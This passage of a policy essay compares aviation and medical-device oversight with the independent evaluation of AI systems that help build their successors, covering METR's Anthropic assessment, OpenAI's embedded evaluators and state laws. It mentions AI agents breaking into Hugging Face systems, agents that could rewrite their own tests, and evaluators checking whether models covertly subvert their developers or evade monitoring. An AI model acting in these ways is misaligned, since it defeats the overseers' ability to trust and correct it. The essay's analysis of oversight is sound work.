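The FAA did not fully solve the problem by running its own tests either. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during recertification of the 737 MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Even when an evaluator owns the simulator, a company can affect the result, for instance if it is allowed to prepare the people taking the test.

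Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For critical design features, the FAA must now check the assumptions about how people will respond before it may delegate the decision that a design meets the standards. A report by the Inspector General made 14 further recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The report also found that the agency still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved designs and had too few engineering resources, according to a Bloomberg story republished by airfreight.news as *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures* describes a later audit that found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production.

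The 737 MAX case shows that a developer's written assessment can mislead an outside authority that lacks the time or expertise to question it. Investigators studied the plane because it crashed, so the case can't show how often delegation fails. It also doesn't establish that the FAA would have found the flaw by doing all the work itself with the engineers it had. The FDA's plans carry a similar risk of misleading the regulator, since the maker produces the results of every test. Fixing the pass criteria in advance removes one opportunity for bias, but someone outside the company would have to inspect the records to learn whether the maker followed those criteria.

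### Where the comparisons fail

The FDA can approve changes in advance partly because a medical device has a limited purpose. A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. The airline's agent might add a tool and begin advising customers on visas. The airline could forbid that, but it could not list the agent's future edits, because the agent has not generated them yet. It could list only kinds of edits, such as changes to the cancellation instructions. An outside reviewer would learn much less from that list, since one change to those instructions might add a request for consent and another might delete the 24-hour rule.

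Medical software also tends to have clearer measures of success. A specialist can look at a scan and say whether ContaCT missed a blockage. This advantage is smaller for some devices, such as a blood test for cancer that Feng and colleagues discuss. Researchers compare the test's results with diagnoses made up to 30 months later, and a result may change what patients and doctors do in the meantime. The airline can learn within days whether a customer disputes a cancellation, but some customers never complain.

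The third difference is who chooses the changes. Engineers at a device company choose a modification and can explain to the FDA why they chose it, whereas a self-modifying system proposes its own modifications. The FDA does consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests limits on how far such updates may go. Under these plans, a model usually learns from new data by a method that its maker has fixed. A self-modifying system may also try to change the method.

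This difference matters less for bio-creep. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the developer may propose any change, even a harmful one, and may adapt to earlier decisions, while approval is based only on the results. The developer could be a self-modifying agent instead of a company, provided that the agent cannot alter the test data. The warning about small losses therefore applies directly to the airline's agent, but the FDA's permission to make changes without a new review is harder to extend to it. A maker generally has to return to the FDA before altering its modification protocol, so even an agent with an approved plan would not be free to rewrite the tests in it.

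## Does independent evaluation keep up with AI that helps build AI?

A device maker has to show the FDA its modification protocol before using it. The companies that build the most capable AI models needed no approval to begin using those models to help build the next ones, and they judged the results by their own tests. Outside organisations had tested finished models for years, but their first assessment of AI-assisted development based on extensive access to a company's internal data came out in November 2026, when AI was already writing most of that company's code.

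### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic first offered its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines regardless of quality.

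People still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In the terms of Pu and colleagues, Claude helps revise the next model's learning procedure, while people keep control of the objective and the criteria for judging the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Claude is therefore a self-modifying system only in a loose sense. It contributes to thousands of small changes, which people accept or reject at many points.

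An experiment from April 2026 shows this division of labour. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Two reference points define the score. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The measure is

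share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the strong model would score 64.6% with the researchers' method and 79.4% with the agents'.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and defined success by writing the scoring rubric. The effort was also unequal, since two people work perhaps 80 hours in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A company that adopted the method because of the 97% result would have learned this only afterwards, so a good score in a small experiment should lead to a larger test before anyone changes the main training procedure.

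Another of Anthropic's tests is close to an internal testing contract. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure in advance. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, but the comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code.

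### Claude as a reviewer of Claude

Several of Anthropic's other measures rely on Claude's judgment. A Claude model judged that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Earlier experiments found that such a judge may share the errors of the model it judges, and nobody outside the company checked these verdicts.

Anthropic did check one of its Claude judges for bias. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, gave various models the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. This judge rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. For another 127 moments, when the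 researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

The second result suggests that the judge does not simply favour AI. But the judge had evidence only of how the researcher's choice turned out. Nobody tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict whether it would have worked.

Claude also checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the review is useful, but it would still have missed about two-thirds.

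Human review has meanwhile become a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend eight hours writing a change and a colleague spent two hours reviewing it. If Claude makes the writing ten times as fast, the job takes 2.8 hours instead of 10, and review accounts for 71% of that time. Even if writing took no time, the whole job would be only five times as fast as before. The company can then save the most time by shortening the review, the step meant to stop bad changes.

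### METR's assessment

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might slow it down. They reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

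Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, and figures on computing, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys and held about 15 interviews. But the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

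The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. In the table below, 1 means no acceleration.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
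| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 is well below the others. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Benchmarks of well-specified tasks also leave out much of what makes a model useful, and Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on more and more of them.

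METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. If the pace has doubled, a year now brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. AI helped mainly as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

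The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, people using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic acknowledges that developers tend to overestimate such gains. Even if the figure were accurate, the whole company would not be 12 times as fast, because experiments take time to run and somebody has to decide what their results mean. An outside evaluator who had only interviewed the staff could have greatly overestimated how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

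### What outsiders could see with access

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's assessments since earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have told readers more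 than "less than two". A reader of the public version might have imagined anything from 1.2 to 1.9.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The company had already been preparing its own analysis, so METR's review may not have changed the decision.

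METR's access changed what outsiders believed. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Most of the evidence of acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who saw only the public models could have concluded that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed.

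Anthropic was not wrong about its own progress, and co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR made that internal view public and pointed out where the company's published account was more reassuring than its private one. METR measured the pace of development and criticised the company's reasoning about risk, but it did not serve as an acceptance gate, because it did not decide which changes Anthropic kept.

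### What the public could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and explain whether its findings depended on the redactions. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

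The material on bottlenecks missing from the public report is especially important. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, and concluded that development could accelerate further. It also disclosed that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data. Another expert might interpret the same data differently, but cannot do so from the public report alone.

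McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious because, if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the details could increase the danger that the assessment is meant to measure. But the company that benefits from the secrecy also decided how much was necessary. A second evaluator with the same confidential access, or a public authority with the power to demand the full report, could check METR's conclusions without publishing the evidence.

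Anthropic could also limit what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore lacked the freedom to choose what to examine, which is part of what NASA calls managerial independence.

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates and relies on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its independence is weaker in other ways. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. Donations do not solve this problem, because an evaluator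 of unreleased models cannot work without the companies' permission.

Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI for the project, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Two or three people could hardly have worked through so much material without such help. But when evaluators use a developer's AI to study that developer, they need to check a sample of the analysis by hand or repeat it with another company's model, because the AI under study is also doing the analysis.

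METR spent a little over half a person-year on one main question at one company. While METR worked, Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models. METR's assessment was still current when it appeared because the team worked inside the company and could include recent models. The review of the August report was slower, coming out 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

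Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI announced its own programme, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on the 16th. The evaluators can receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

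ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the four firms divide the work. Apollo will ask whether models could covertly act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's role is close to consulting. It may improve the models, but a firm that helps debug a training run should not be the only one to judge how well the run went.

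Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, about two person-years of work. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to subvert them during internal use. The terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are more specific than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

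A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company from rumours, but an employee's account of a serious problem may not reach the public unless documents support it.

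Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read staff's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

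Von Arx worries that an evaluator who knows only what the company chose to show may never learn that a relevant test exists, though employees can tell the evaluator which records to ask for. The FAA had a similar difficulty with Boeing, whose safety assessments it did not fully understand. There is already some evidence that outside review can help at OpenAI. METR reported gaps in the company's internal monitoring coverage in October 2026, and OpenAI extended that coverage.

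### Rules about which step comes first

The companies have also begun to require checks between the stages of a model's life. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

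OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, staff use and public release as separate stages. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next, and the risks change at each step. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without live internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, once employees use the model, it may reach the internet and the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment and on real-time monitoring. The company expects the new process to slow its releases.

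When AI helps build AI, the point at which staff start using a model matters more than its public release. Employees can use a model to design its successor months before any customer sees it, and METR found that unreleased models accounted for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. An outside evaluation timed to the public launch would therefore come after the model had already influenced the next one.

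Anthropic has adopted a rule for this earlier step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. He called the wait an experiment. Two weeks is enough to run a large set of prepared tests, but METR's assessment took eleven weeks. To contribute to the decision, outsiders need their tests, access and staff ready before the model exists. The wait will also achieve little unless the company decides in advance which results would extend it.

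Anthropic separately delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. This gives its safety staff more time, but the delay isn't tied to a defined test. OpenAI's proposal at the end of November would link progress more directly to evidence. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on a series of capability limits, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass one. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

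OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Outsiders cannot verify the results OpenAI has published for its models because they come from internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below a limit while its models became much more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

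All these rules require some evaluation before a model's next use, so they are stricter than letting development continue and checking later. But each company wrote its own rules and can change them, shorten a wait or accept a weak safety case. The outside assessors would report the result afterwards.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers of frontier models to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Both laws explicitly cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including loss of control, so developers must also account for dangerous models they have not released. The policy analyst Dean Ball discusses both laws in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from early 2026.

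Neither California's law nor New York's prescribes particular safeguards or has a mechanism for checking in advance that a company follows its own plan. Both require incident reports. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadlines for critical safety incidents as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports can help others avoid the same failure, but they come after it has happened.

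Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

None of the three laws requires outside evaluation before an AI system modifies itself or a company uses one model to build the next. Even the Illinois audits are annual, while the changes they might examine happen every day. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company now makes as much progress between audits as it used to make in two years. An annual audit can check whether a company kept its records and applied its own rules, but it cannot stop a particular change before the model's successors inherit it. The FDA's change control plans do more to put evaluation before modification, because the agency must approve them in advance.

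### Self-assessment, audits and standards

Before AI wrote much of its own code, government advice favoured starting with internal tests. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications agency, said that independent evaluation often starts with self-assessment, because companies have access to the relevant material and internal methods were then more mature than outside ones. But the agency thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since companies may be more forgiving of their own products. It recommended that auditors also check whether the company has an internal reviewer who has enough authority and does not work on the system.

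Two trade associations warned the agency that companies might assess themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. Anthropic's two August reports fit this concern, because the private one contained doubts that the public one left out. If Anthropic had expected to publish everything, it might not have written down that the factor of two was plausible, and METR would have had less to find. This is an argument for giving outsiders confidential access.

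Ball, writing two years after the agency, opposed government standards for the safety or testing of frontier models at that time. He doubted that officials could design good ones and expected advanced AI to change what is possible and what is desirable. He supported private audits, with public oversight, that would check whether companies follow their published safety policies. He compared this to financial reporting, where a law requiring a retailer to publish its income would do little for investors if nobody audited the figure. Audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average.

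Ball's warning about premature standards resembles the objection to building a complete test platform before anyone knows how the system fails. Regulators could easily have written detailed rules for the public release of chatbots and missed the internal use of coding agents. But the comparison with accounting is imperfect, because financial auditors apply principles that a separate organisation wrote, whereas under Ball's proposal an AI auditor would apply the developer's own policy. A company could therefore pass its audit by promising little. An audit would be a stronger check if someone outside the company first judged whether the policy was adequate, even without setting one standard for the whole industry.

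Better reporting would need less agreement. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. METR had to spend weeks inside one company to estimate some of these quantities. If every developer measured them the same way and gave the results to a confidential reviewer, a small evaluator could notice a sudden change and decide where to look more closely.

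Evaluators also have to choose which uses of AI need the strictest checks. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how strict the checks should be. An agent could write an entire charting program without much danger, while a one-line change to the training data could affect every later model.

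Access is a better criterion. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents already have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. Testing only the finished model might not reveal this, because the evaluator would not know which hidden behaviour to look for. A company could let an agent edit charting tools under ordinary code review, but require a technically independent evaluator before the agent may change training data, monitoring or tests. For those changes, it should also keep logs that the agent cannot edit and let outside assessors read them, since the people who want the next model finished soon would otherwise decide whether the evaluator was strict enough.
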